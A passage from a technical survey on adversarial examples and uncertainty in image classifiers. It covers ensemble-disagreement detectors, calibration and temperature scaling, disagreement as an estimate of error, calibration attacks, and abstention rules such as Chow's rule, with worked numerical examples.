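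Part of the conflict could come from whether researchers measure the number of successful attacks that transfer or the share that do. Suppose an attack fools one ordinary network on 90 of 100 images, and 45 of those also fool a second. After adversarial training, the attack fools the first network on only 40 images, but 32 of those also fool the second. The number that transfer falls from 45 to 32, while the share rises from 50% to 80%. In that case, adversarial training would leave fewer adversarial examples, but comparing copies of the network would expose a smaller share of them.

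### Disagreement as an alarm

Shu and colleagues propose sending any image on which two copies disagree to a person or a different classifier. The amount of extra work depends on how often copies disagree about ordinary images.

Suppose there are five copies, and each one departs from the usual label on 1% of clean images. If they do so independently, the share of clean images that trigger the alarm is

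1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

If all five depart on the same images and at least two of their labels differ, the share is only 1%. Suppose that one image in 1,000 is adversarial and the alarm catches 90% of those. Out of a million images, it catches 900 attacks. At the 4.9% rate, it also raises about 49,000 false alarms, or 54 for every attack it catches. Even at the 1% rate, it raises 11 false alarms for every attack it catches.

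Real copies can disagree much more often. An alarm based on all 50 copies would have gone off for up to half of Lockfisch and colleagues' medical images. Some of these alarms would still be useful, because when two copies disagree, at least one is wrong. A hospital might want a second opinion on those images even if no one had attacked them.

The number of attacks that the alarm misses is harder to estimate. If an example fooled each other copy independently with a probability of 36%, Katzir and Elovici's average for CIFAR-10, it would fool all four others only 1.7% of the time. But some examples fool nearly every copy and others fool almost none. Let X be the share of copies that an example fools. If its mean is 0.36 and its standard deviation is 0.45, as Katzir and Elovici report, then once an example has fooled one other copy, the chance that it fools another is

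(0.36² + 0.45²) / 0.36 = 92%

The same two figures imply that at least about 27% of the examples would fool all four other copies. The alarm would still go off if the copies gave different wrong labels, but its failure rate could be far higher than 1.7%. Adding more copies would help less than the calculation assuming independence suggests.

An attacker can also choose which networks to build attacks on. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a study with 240,000 altered images, found that testing a detector with attacks from a single source network can substantially understate its vulnerability. An alarm that catches attacks built on one network might therefore do worse against attacks built on several.

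### Mutual information as a detector

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compare two scores that use probabilities instead of hard labels. One is predictive entropy, the entropy of the average prediction. The other is mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions:

mutual information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

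Here H is the entropy. Suppose two copies each choose between "cat" and "dog". The scores, in nats, are:

| Probability of "cat" from each copy | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is high when a picture is ambiguous or when the copies of the network disagree, while mutual information is high only when they disagree. Both scores are low if an attack makes all the copies assign high probability to the same wrong label.

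Smith and Gal used dropout instead of retrained copies, running each image through one network 20 times with different neurons switched off each time. They used the AUC to measure how well each score separated adversarial photographs of cats and dogs from clean and noisy ones. The AUC is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean or noisy one, so guessing gives 0.5. Mutual information had AUCs from about 0.5 to 0.73, too low to detect adversarial images reliably.

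Predictive entropy did much worse, with an AUC of 0.04 to 0.07 against the two iterative attacks, because the network's predictions were almost always more confident on attacked images than on ordinary ones. Flagging unusually confident predictions instead would raise the AUC above 0.9, but an attacker could avoid detection by stopping closer to the boundary.

Dropout may be part of the problem. Smith and Gal mapped a network's uncertainty over generated images of digits and found "holes" where the network was confident about nonsensical images. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting weights filled some of these holes. This suggests that separately trained networks provide information that variations on a single network do not, though Smith and Gal did not measure how much combining networks would improve detection.

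### Attackers who know about the detector

A detector can work well until an attacker takes it into account. Feinman and colleagues found in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that dropout uncertainty clearly separated adversarial digits from clean and equally noisy ones. Carlini and Wagner then tested the method in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The detector caught 96% of simple attacks with less than 1% false alarms, and 75% of examples from a stronger attack. When they designed an attack with the detector in mind, it succeeded 98% of the time.

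Newer defences have held up better in their own tests. *USAD* (2026) compares a batch of inputs with clean data instead of judging each input separately. It detected 81.8% of adversarial batches with only ten examples each, even when the attack was designed to evade it. The method could reveal that someone is attacking a system, but it would not identify a single altered image among ordinary traffic.

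*AdROD* (2026) protects object detectors for self-driving cars with an ensemble of generated networks. Its tests included an attacker who tried to hide an object while keeping the networks' outputs close together. The extra goal did not make the attack stronger, and giving it too much weight made the attack worse at hiding the object. This suggests that forcing agreement can weaken the attack. But the attacker practised on a substitute ensemble, so the result does not show what would happen if the real networks leaked.

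Keeping the deployed copy secret also offers some protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that attacks on a malware detector succeeded 90% of the time against the network they targeted and 35% of the time against a copy trained with a different random seed.

### Sampling around an input

A defense doesn't need to retrain the network if the area around an adversarial example reveals that it is adversarial. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017), Cao and Gong propose a method that draws random points from a small hypercube around the input and uses their most common label instead of the network's label for the input itself. In one test, they altered a handwritten 0 to get each of the nine wrong labels, then drew 10,000 points around each altered image, changing every pixel by up to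 0.3. For most of these adversarial examples, the majority of the points got the correct label, "0".

This would not happen with a flat boundary. Random changes are as likely to move an image towards a flat boundary as away from it, so an image just past the boundary would keep its wrong label in slightly more than half of the samples (ignoring the limits on pixel values). A majority for the correct label suggests that the boundary bends around the adversarial example, so the wrong class fills less than half of the nearby space. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundary curves clearly in a few directions, which makes this plausible.

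Region-based classification fails when the wrong label also wins the vote. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) created adversarial examples that evaded this defence by keeping their wrong labels under small random changes. They then looked farther from each example, measuring the distance to the boundary in many random directions and recording which class lay on the other side. The boundaries around these examples still differed from those around clean images. He, Li and Song tested only a few attacks and acknowledge that other attacks might imitate clean images better.

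### Why the wrong label can be so confident

An adversarial example need not be close to the boundary, or even inside the output band. Suppose a network gives a digit 1 a logit gap of 10 over "7", and an attack closes the gap at a steady rate of 10 per unit of distance. With only these two classes, the output band between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 covers logit gaps from −2.2 to 2.2:

| Length of the change | Logit gap | Probability of "7" | In the output band? |
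|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.005% | No |
| 0.9 | 1 | 27% | Yes |
| 1.1 | −1 | 73% | Yes |
| 2 | −10 | 99.995% | No |

The attack moves the input across the uncertain band and into a region where the network confidently gives the wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this on MNIST, where one network mislabelled 89.4% of attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. As they increased the size of the change to the input, the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range and the scores became more extreme.

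High dimensions make such large score changes possible with small changes to each pixel. In a linear classifier with n pixels and an average weight of size m, changing every pixel by ε in the worst direction changes the score by

ε × m × n

With ε = 0.25, m = 0.1 and 784 pixels, the score changes by 19.6. If the signs of the pixel changes were random and the weights were all the same size, the typical change would be only 0.7.

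Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) argue in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples arise mainly from a network's uncertainty about its own predictions. They mean uncertainty in the logit gaps, which determines how errors increase with the size of an attack. The network can still be confident in a wrong answer, because a small gap on the clean image makes the decision boundary easier to reach but does not stop an attack from going far beyond it.

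Disagreement between retrained copies can still reveal an example that has left the output band. Suppose a second copy also starts with a gap of 10, but the same attack closes it by 2.5 per unit of length. After a change of length 2, the first copy gives "7" a probability of 99.995%, while the second gives "1" a probability of 99.3%. If the attack continues past a length of 4, the second copy also switches to "7" and the disagreement disappears.

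## Confidence and calibration near the boundary

Attacked images show that a confident label can be wrong. A network's confidence is the probability it gives to the hard label, and calibration is the agreement between that confidence and how often the network's labels are right. If a network is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If only 60% are correct, the network is overconfident.

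The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, often 15 of them, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| is their number and N is the total number of predictions.

A classifier can have a low ECE and still be poorly calibrated near the decision boundary. Suppose its confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.6 on the 10% of inputs closest to the boundary, and it is perfectly calibrated on the rest. If those closest inputs fill their own bin, the ECE is only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. But the calibration error near the boundary is 0.2, and predicted labels there are wrong twice as often as the confidence implies.

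The ECE can even be zero despite this problem, because its bins group inputs by confidence, regardless of their distance from the boundary. If another tenth of the inputs, far from the boundary, also has a confidence of 0.8 but is always labelled correctly, the two groups share a bin with an accuracy of 0.8, which equals its confidence.

Good calibration doesn't make labels stable either. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) points out that a tiny shift in probability near 0.5 can flip a label without raising the calibration error. Suppose half of a set of scrawled digits are 4s and half are 9s. If one copy of a classifier gives every digit a 0.51 probability of being a 4 and another copy gives 0.49, both are almost perfectly calibrated on the set, but they disagree on every label.

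### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

K is the number of classes. T is chosen after training, using labelled images the network has not seen. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart.

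With two classes and temperature T, the output band from 0.1 to 0.9 covers logit gaps between −2.2T and 2.2T. In the threshold example, the band is 0.044 wide at T = 1, 0.088 at T = 2 and 0.022 at T = 0.5. The boundary stays at 0.5 because dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change which one is highest. Even if each retrained copy gets its own temperature, every hard label stays the same, and so does the uncertainty region.

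The choice of T can therefore greatly change a region defined by a band while leaving one defined by disagreement unchanged. Modern networks are often so confident that an unadjusted band contains few inputs. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median confidence above 0.99999 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, so a band from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves out at least half of the photographs and probably far more.

A single temperature also can't correct a local error without changing confidence elsewhere. Suppose the earlier example has two classes and the well-calibrated inputs all have a confidence of 0.95. Lowering the confidence near the boundary from 0.8 to 0.6 requires a temperature of about 3.4. That temperature also lowers the other inputs' confidence from 0.95 to 0.70, so the ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.22.

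With more than two classes, temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose that in one image the second class is 1.5 logits behind the top class and the other eight are too far behind to matter. In another image, all nine other classes are 3.5 logits behind the top class. The confidences for the two images are 0.82 and 0.79 at T = 1, but 0.95 and 0.99 at T = 0.5.

### Calibration at different distances

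In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the local error directly on ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They estimated each image's distance to the boundary with Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, then sorted each dataset by distance into ten groups of equal size.

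Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the boundary, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. Overconfidence was generally greatest for the images closest to the boundary, and ECE was close to zero for the farthest ones. The overall trend held on ImageNet, but the group closest to the boundary was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set and less overfitting may explain this.

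They also trained each network five times and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied between runs. On all three datasets, the variance was much higher for images close to the boundary. This is close to a direct test of whether retrained copies disagree mostly near the boundary, but it measures differences in probabilities rather than hard labels.

Part of this pattern follows from the shape of the softmax. With two classes, raising the logit gap from 0 to 0.5 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.62, while raising it from 5 to 5.5 moves the probability only from 0.993 to 0.996. Retraining could therefore shift every logit gap by the same amount and still produce much more variance in the probabilities near the boundary. Even so, the result supports using an input's closeness to one network's boundary as a rough warning that other copies may behave differently.

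### Softer labels near the boundary

Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, which rewards ever higher confidence. Label smoothing uses softer targets. With K classes and a smoothing level ε, the correct class gets

1 − ε + ε/K

and each of the others gets ε/K. For ten classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

Qin and colleagues vary ε with boundary distance, in a method called AR-AdaLS. They divide the training images into ten groups by distance and do the same with a separate validation set. After each pass through the training data, they compare confidence with accuracy in each validation group and adjust the target for the matching training group:

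new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The number α sets the speed of the adjustment. If a group has a confidence of 0.8, an accuracy of 0.6 and a target of 1, then α = 0.1 lowers the target to 0.98. Well-calibrated groups keep their targets.

The table gives the resulting ECE. The corrupted images have added noise, blur, bad weather and similar changes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted ImageNet |
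|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49% | 6.11% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80% | 4.26% | not reported | not reported |
| Label smoothing | 1.07% | 2.76% | 10.1% | 8.1% |
| Adaptive smoothing without distance groups | 1.23% | 2.65% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.64% | 2.27% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Average of several ordinary networks | 0.90% | 2.21% | 6.5% | 4.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the two adaptive methods, since they differ only in whether they use distance. Grouping by distance roughly halved the ECE on CIFAR-10 and cut it by a third on the corrupted version. On CIFAR-100 it reduced the ECE by 0.38 points, not much more than the variation between runs, and Mixup did better, with an ECE of 1.69%. AR-AdaLS hardly changed accuracy and reduced the variance between runs.

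### Later evidence on margins and calibration

Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, build on this link without repeating the ten-group comparison. They define the true margin of an input as the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit, so a mislabelled input has a negative margin. The robust margin is the lowest true margin within a distance ε of the input. They prove that

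ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of exp(−robust margin)

An input with a robust margin of 5 adds 0.007 to the sum that is averaged, while one with a margin of −1 adds 2.7. Inputs close to the boundary or on the wrong side of it therefore dominate the bound.

The bound gives a reason to try increasing the robust margins, but it is too loose to predict a classifier's actual ECE. Each input the classifier mislabels contributes at least 1, so with ten classes and an error rate of 20%, the right-hand side is at least 1.8, whereas ECE cannot exceed 1.

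Morosini and colleagues did this by adding two penalties to the training loss, one for changes in the probabilities under attack and one for steep changes in the margin. On CIFAR-10, the ECE fell with all four optimisers they tried. It fell from 6.5% to 1.9% with Muon, but only from 2.0% to 1.7% with SAM, a difference within the variation between runs. With stochastic gradient descent, the steepness penalty alone worked about as well as both together. Accuracy also rose by up to 4.9 points, so larger robust margins may not explain all of the improvement in calibration.

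Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the data, but this does not always improve calibration. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier comparison in which adversarially trained networks had an average ECE of 8.8%, against 27.2% for ordinary ones. Across a broader set of models, however, adversarial training made calibration worse.

### Whether distance adds anything to confidence

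Confidence also tends to fall near the boundary, so measuring distance is worth the extra computation only if it catches errors that confidence misses. *RAT* (2025) tested this on predictions above a chosen confidence level. As that level rose, every score became worse at separating right labels from wrong ones, but boundary distance worsened the least. This suggests that boundary distance can reveal some confident mistakes.

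Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, got a mostly negative result with a less computationally intensive test. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight rotation, blur or JPEG compression, and recorded whether the predicted label stayed the same. On clean images, the resulting score was worse than softmax confidence at detecting errors in every family of networks, and for some families it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

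They explain this with an inequality. If a change to the image flips its label, then

logit lead ≤ √2 × length of the change in the logits

where the lead is the gap between the top two logits of the original image. For example, a lead of 3 cannot disappear if the logits move by a total of 2, because √2 × 2 = 2.83. The original output already contains the lead, so testing the altered images can add information only through how far the logits move. Among images with similar leads, that movement predicted errors with an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

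The two results are compatible because an attack searches for the shortest path to the boundary, and mild changes rarely follow it. Kalita and Singh's score did help when confidence itself was misleading. It distinguished attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An attacker who knew about the score could evade it, but far fewer attacks succeeded.

The inequality also gives a guarantee that is easy to obtain. Kalita and Singh measure how far the logits move under the six changes on a set of unlabelled images. They multiply each image's largest movement by √2 and set a threshold at a high percentile of the results. A new image passes if its lead exceeds the threshold. With the 95th percentile, the chance that an image both passes and gets a different label under any of the six changes is at most about 5%, provided that new images resemble those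 used to set the threshold. The guarantee does not cover attacks or retrained copies.

### Averaging retrained copies

A deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several networks, usually retrained copies:

p̄(x) = (p_1(x) + … + p_M(x)) / M

If three copies give "positive" probabilities of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.25, the average is 0.71, although the copies' confidence in their own labels averages 0.88. If they give 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 instead, both averages are 0.98. Averaging therefore lowers confidence mainly where the copies disagree, which a single temperature cannot do.

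The ensemble's confidence cannot be higher than the average confidence of its members. This usually helps because single networks tend to be overconfident. In Qin and colleagues' tests, averaging cut the ECE on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 10.7% to 4.2%, which AR-AdaLS on a single network did not match. Combining the two methods lowered the ECE to 4.0%, but only when the smoothing used the confidence of the whole ensemble. But *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) found only a modest improvement from averaging three seeds on 271 brain scans.

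Changing the temperature can change an ensemble's label without changing any member's label. Suppose that three members have logit gaps of 4, −1 and −1 in favour of "positive", so at any temperature the first member's label is "positive" and the other two members' labels are "negative". At T = 1 the average probability of "positive" is 0.507, so the ensemble's label is "positive". At T = 0.5 the average is 0.413, so the ensemble's label is "negative".

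Even when an ensemble's average prediction is well calibrated, disagreement among its members may not measure epistemic uncertainty. In Young's example with a hidden bit, every trained network's prediction approached 50%. In an ideal Bayesian ensemble, half of the members would make confident predictions based on one value of the bit, and half based on the other. Both ensembles have a calibrated average of 50%, but only the Bayesian members disagree strongly.

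The amount of disagreement is not a probability of error either. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) ranks predictions by the same quantity as Smith and Gal's mutual information, but explicitly does not treat it as a calibrated probability of error. If two copies give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their mutual information is 0.637 nats, but a copy picked at random has a 50% chance of being wrong.

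### Estimating the error rate from disagreement

Two equally accurate copies of a network can disagree on at most twice as many inputs as each one mislabels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate is usually close to the error rate. They trained 100 copies of a ResNet18 on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. When only the initial weights differed, the average error was 33.7% and the average pair disagreed on 30.7% of test images. When only the order of the training images differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

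This is the generalization disagreement equality. It lets us estimate a network's error rate without labels, by training a second copy and counting how often the two disagree. Across many settings, the error rate of copies trained on the same data was typically 1 to 1.3 times their disagreement rate. If that range holds for Shu and colleagues' MobileNets, which have error rates of about 7.5%, a pair disagrees on roughly 6% to 7.5% of test photographs. The error rates alone allow a much wider range.

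Calibration explains why the two rates can match. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and consider all the inputs that a share q of the copies label "A":

1. Two random copies disagree if one says "A" and the other says "B". The probability is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
2. If the vote shares are calibrated, a share q of these inputs really belong to A and the remaining 1 − q belong to B.
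3. A random copy is wrong on an A with probability 1 − q and on a B with probability q. Its error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is again 2q(1 − q).

With q = 0.8, both rates are 32%. Since they match for every value of q, they also match over the whole dataset.

Step 2 is a strong assumption. At q = 1 it means that a unanimous label is always right, which rules out mistakes that all the copies share. The overall error and disagreement rates can be close even when the assumption fails. In the table of five models and ten digits, the models had an error rate of 30%, and pairs of models disagreed on an average of 28% of the digits. All five models mislabelled digit a, so its error rate was 100% and its disagreement rate was zero. On each of six other digits, only one model was wrong, so the error rate was 20% and the pairwise disagreement rate was 40%. The differences between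 error and disagreement nearly cancelled in the overall rates. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar balance in real networks.

The average gap between error and disagreement is provably at most the class-aggregated calibration error, which measures the calibration of the vote shares for every class, not only the winning one. For copies of the network with different initial weights, this limit was 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.0.

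Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the theorem follows almost immediately from this strong definition of calibration. The average disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's probabilities, so it matches the true error rate if those probabilities are right. Ordinary ECE covers only the predicted class, so an ECE of zero is not enough. Checking the stronger condition on new data requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this circularity.

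Kirsch and Gal also tested 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset that adds shrunken ImageNet photographs to it. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on the familiar photographs, and it was worse overall on the new ones. The assumption is therefore weakest on the inputs where the networks disagree most. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration measures did not explain.

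Disagreement may thus be a useful estimate even where the proof does not apply. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared models on two datasets that differed from their training data. Agreement ranked the models by accuracy better on the dataset with the much larger calibration error (rank correlation 0.979, against 0.926 on the other). But a good ranking does not mean that the estimated error rates are right. Jiang and colleagues found that the equality held approximately for many shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, but failed for others, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches.

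### High confidence far from the data

Inputs away from a boundary can also be unreliable. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that a ReLU network's confidence in some label approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in nearly every direction.

The proof uses the flat cells that make up the response surface of logits. As an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a cell that extends to infinity and never leaves it, because the network has a finite number of cells. From there on, each logit is a linear function of α. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that cell, the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

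Suppose the logit gap between two classes is 2α − 1. The winning class then has probability 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 3 and more than 99.999999% at α = 10. Temperature scaling only delays this increase. With T = 5, the probability is 97.8% at α = 10 but above 99.999% by α = 30. An input with large α can also be very far from any boundary, so neither its confidence nor its distance from the boundary gives a warning.

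Comparing retrained copies of a classifier might reveal uncertainty that a single copy's confidence doesn't reflect. In Young's linear model, multiplying an input by ten multiplies both the average score and its spread between seeds by ten. If 16% of copies gave the original input a negative score, 16% also give the scaled input a negative score, although nearly every copy is now far more confident. Deep networks don't necessarily behave this way.

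Hein and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values can't exceed 1. But networks can still assign high confidence to noise within the valid range. To reduce this, Hein and colleagues fill half of each training batch with noise images and penalise high confidence on them. A stronger version searches around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and penalises that. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images, with similar test error on the original task.

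The remedy works only for the kinds of noise used in training and the inputs to which the effect happens to carry over. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data.

### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can also ruin a network's calibration without changing any of its labels. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, describe four ways to do this:

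- An underconfidence attack shrinks the lead of the predicted class, which moves the input towards the boundary without crossing it.
- An overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class.
- A maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct labels and raises it in wrong ones.
- A random confidence attack gives each input an arbitrary target confidence.

The third attack has a simple worst case. If a network with K classes and accuracy q has a confidence of 1/K in every correct label and 1 in every wrong one, its ECE is

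q × (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − q/K

For ten classes and an accuracy of 90%, this is 0.91. Someone who monitors only accuracy would notice nothing, even though the confidence scores would be misleading. Obadinma and colleagues could run their attacks using only queries to the network, and the defences they tried had significant limitations.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured the damage from small changes that keep the label. They changed each colour value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale for CIFAR-10 and by at most 2 for ImageNet. The last column gives the ECE after the most harmful of four attacks:

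| Training | Data | ECE without an attack | ECE after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 3.06% | 18.79% |
| Ordinary | ImageNet | 3.70% | 47.23% |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 20.69% | 25.59% |
| Adversarial | ImageNet | 9.03% | 13.54% |

Adversarial training limited the damage on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without any attack than the ordinary network was after the attack.

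### Certified bounds on calibration

Since a better attack might do more damage, Emde and colleagues also compute bounds on the worst case. They start with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and combines the network's outputs. For each input, existing methods can then guarantee that no change up to a chosen L2 length alters the smoothed label or moves the confidence below a lower limit l or above an upper limit u.

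The easier bound is for the Brier score, here the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where a correct label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The worst case puts every correct prediction at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit:

certified Brier score = average of (1 − l)² for correct labels and u² for wrong ones

Suppose a correct prediction has a confidence of 0.8, with limits of 0.7 and 0.9, and a wrong one has a confidence of 0.6, with limits of 0.5 and 0.8. The current score is (0.04 + 0.36)/2 = 0.20. No permitted change can raise the score above the certified score of (0.09 + 0.64)/2 = 0.365.

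A bound on the ECE is harder to compute, because a small change in confidence can move a prediction into another bin and alter the averages of both. Emde and colleagues turn the problem into a search over all possible bin assignments and confidence values, and solve it approximately. The search may miss the worst combination, so the result estimates the certified calibration error but is not a strict guarantee. Both calculations need the true labels, so they describe a test set and can't certify the confidence of a single new prediction. A retrained copy has its own confidence limits and would need a separate certificate.

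## Abstaining inside the region

A hospital or bank that uses a classifier has to decide for each input whether to accept the label or abstain. Abstaining means passing the input to a person or another system, which takes time and money. The simplest decision rule is to compare that expense with the harm a wrong label could do.

### Chow's rule

Let a wrong label cost 1, a correct label 0 and an abstention c. If the highest class probability is p_max, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − p_max, so abstaining is cheaper when

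p_max < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition. With two classes and c = 0.1, the rule abstains when neither class has a probability of at least 0.9, which is the output band from 0.1 to 0.9. With two classes and c of 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because one class always has a probability of at least 0.5.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Detavernier and De Bock (2025) point out in *Robustness quantification* that 1 − p_max is the chance of an error only when the model matches the distribution that produces the inputs.

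In the threshold example with c = 0.1, the sigmoid with a slope of 100 abstains only between 0.478 and 0.522. But if the true threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a number x in that range is positive with probability (x − 0.4)/0.2. With these probabilities, Chow's rule abstains from 0.42 to 0.58, a region more than three times as wide. At 0.45, the expected loss from answering is 0.007 according to the network's output, but it is actually 0.25, well above the loss of 0.1 from abstaining.

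### Coverage and selective risk

Evaluating a classifier that can abstain requires two measures. Coverage is the share of inputs it labels, and selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if more confident predictions are more often correct, also lowers selective risk.

Take ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, with mistakes in third, eighth and tenth place. The last two columns give the total cost of the mistakes and abstentions:

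| Predictions kept | Coverage | Mistakes | Selective risk | Total cost, c = 0.1 | Total cost, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 2 | 22% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | 0% | 0.8 | 2.4 |

When the penalty for abstaining is small, the best choice in the table is to keep only two predictions. At c = 0.3, it is better to keep seven and accept one mistake. A perfect ranking would put all three mistakes last and reach zero risk at 70% coverage. This ranking falls short mainly because it places a confident mistake third.

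*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) splits the gap between a real classifier and this ideal into five sources of error, and explains why calibration alone can't fix a bad ranking. With two classes, for example, temperature scaling changes the confidences but keeps their order, so every row of the table stays the same. Improving the ranking requires new information, which Rabanser gets by comparing the predictions of checkpoints, versions of one network saved during training. This takes much less computation than training separate copies.

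### Neutral zones

Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025), in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, call the set of predictions that go to a person a neutral zone. They tested it on viruses used in gene therapy, which a network sorted by their cargo: none, single-stranded DNA or double-stranded DNA. After calibrating the probabilities, they computed a reliability score

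R = exp(−2λ × arccos(√p_max))

with λ = 1, and deferred every prediction with a score below 0.445. On 310 test samples this deferred 107 predictions, including 37 of the 51 mistakes. Among the other 203, the error rate was 6.9%. Moving the threshold gave these results:

| Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5% |
| 73.2% | 8.4% |
| 65.5% | 6.9% |
| 58.7% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 3.9% |
| about 20% | 0% |

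The formula comes from a geometric distance between probability vectors, but it depends only on p_max and rises with it, so it ranks predictions exactly as Chow's rule does. A score of 0.445 corresponds to a p_max of about 0.845, so this neutral zone is Chow's rule with c = 0.155. Referring 107 cases avoided 37 mistakes, which is worthwhile if a referral is less than about a third as bad as a mistake.

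Calibration helped very little. It reduced the network's overall error rate from 16.8% to 16.5%. At the same deferral rate, the uncalibrated probabilities caught 71.2% of mistakes, and four calibration methods caught between 70.0% and 73.1%.

Das and colleagues chose the threshold to keep the error rate at or below 5% on the training data, which doesn't guarantee that it will stay there on new data. The 6.9% on new data could be bad luck, since it rests on only 14 mistakes, but networks also tend to make fewer errors on data they have trained on.

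### How wrong the model could be

Even when the error in the probabilities is unknown, one can ask how large it would have to be to change the label. Detavernier and De Bock call this robustness quantification. Unlike boundary distance, it keeps the input fixed and measures how much the model must change before the label does.

Their first version applies to models that assign a joint probability to each combination of a class and an input. It mixes the model's distribution p with an arbitrary distribution p*:

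(1 − ε)p + εp*

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest ε at which some p* changes the label. The most damaging p* puts all its probability on the runner-up class and this exact input. If Δ is the difference between the top two joint probabilities, the answer is

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

For an input with joint probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, Δ is 0.04 and ε is 0.038. For a much rarer input with joint probabilities of 0.0006 and 0.00001, ε is only about 0.0006, even though the model is 98% confident about this input and 75% confident about the common one. The score can therefore flag a confident prediction that Chow's rule would accept, because the input is unusual.

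The first tests used artificial data with four features and naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class. As training sets shrank from 100 examples to 25, or differed more from the test data, the usual uncertainty scores got worse faster than the robustness scores.

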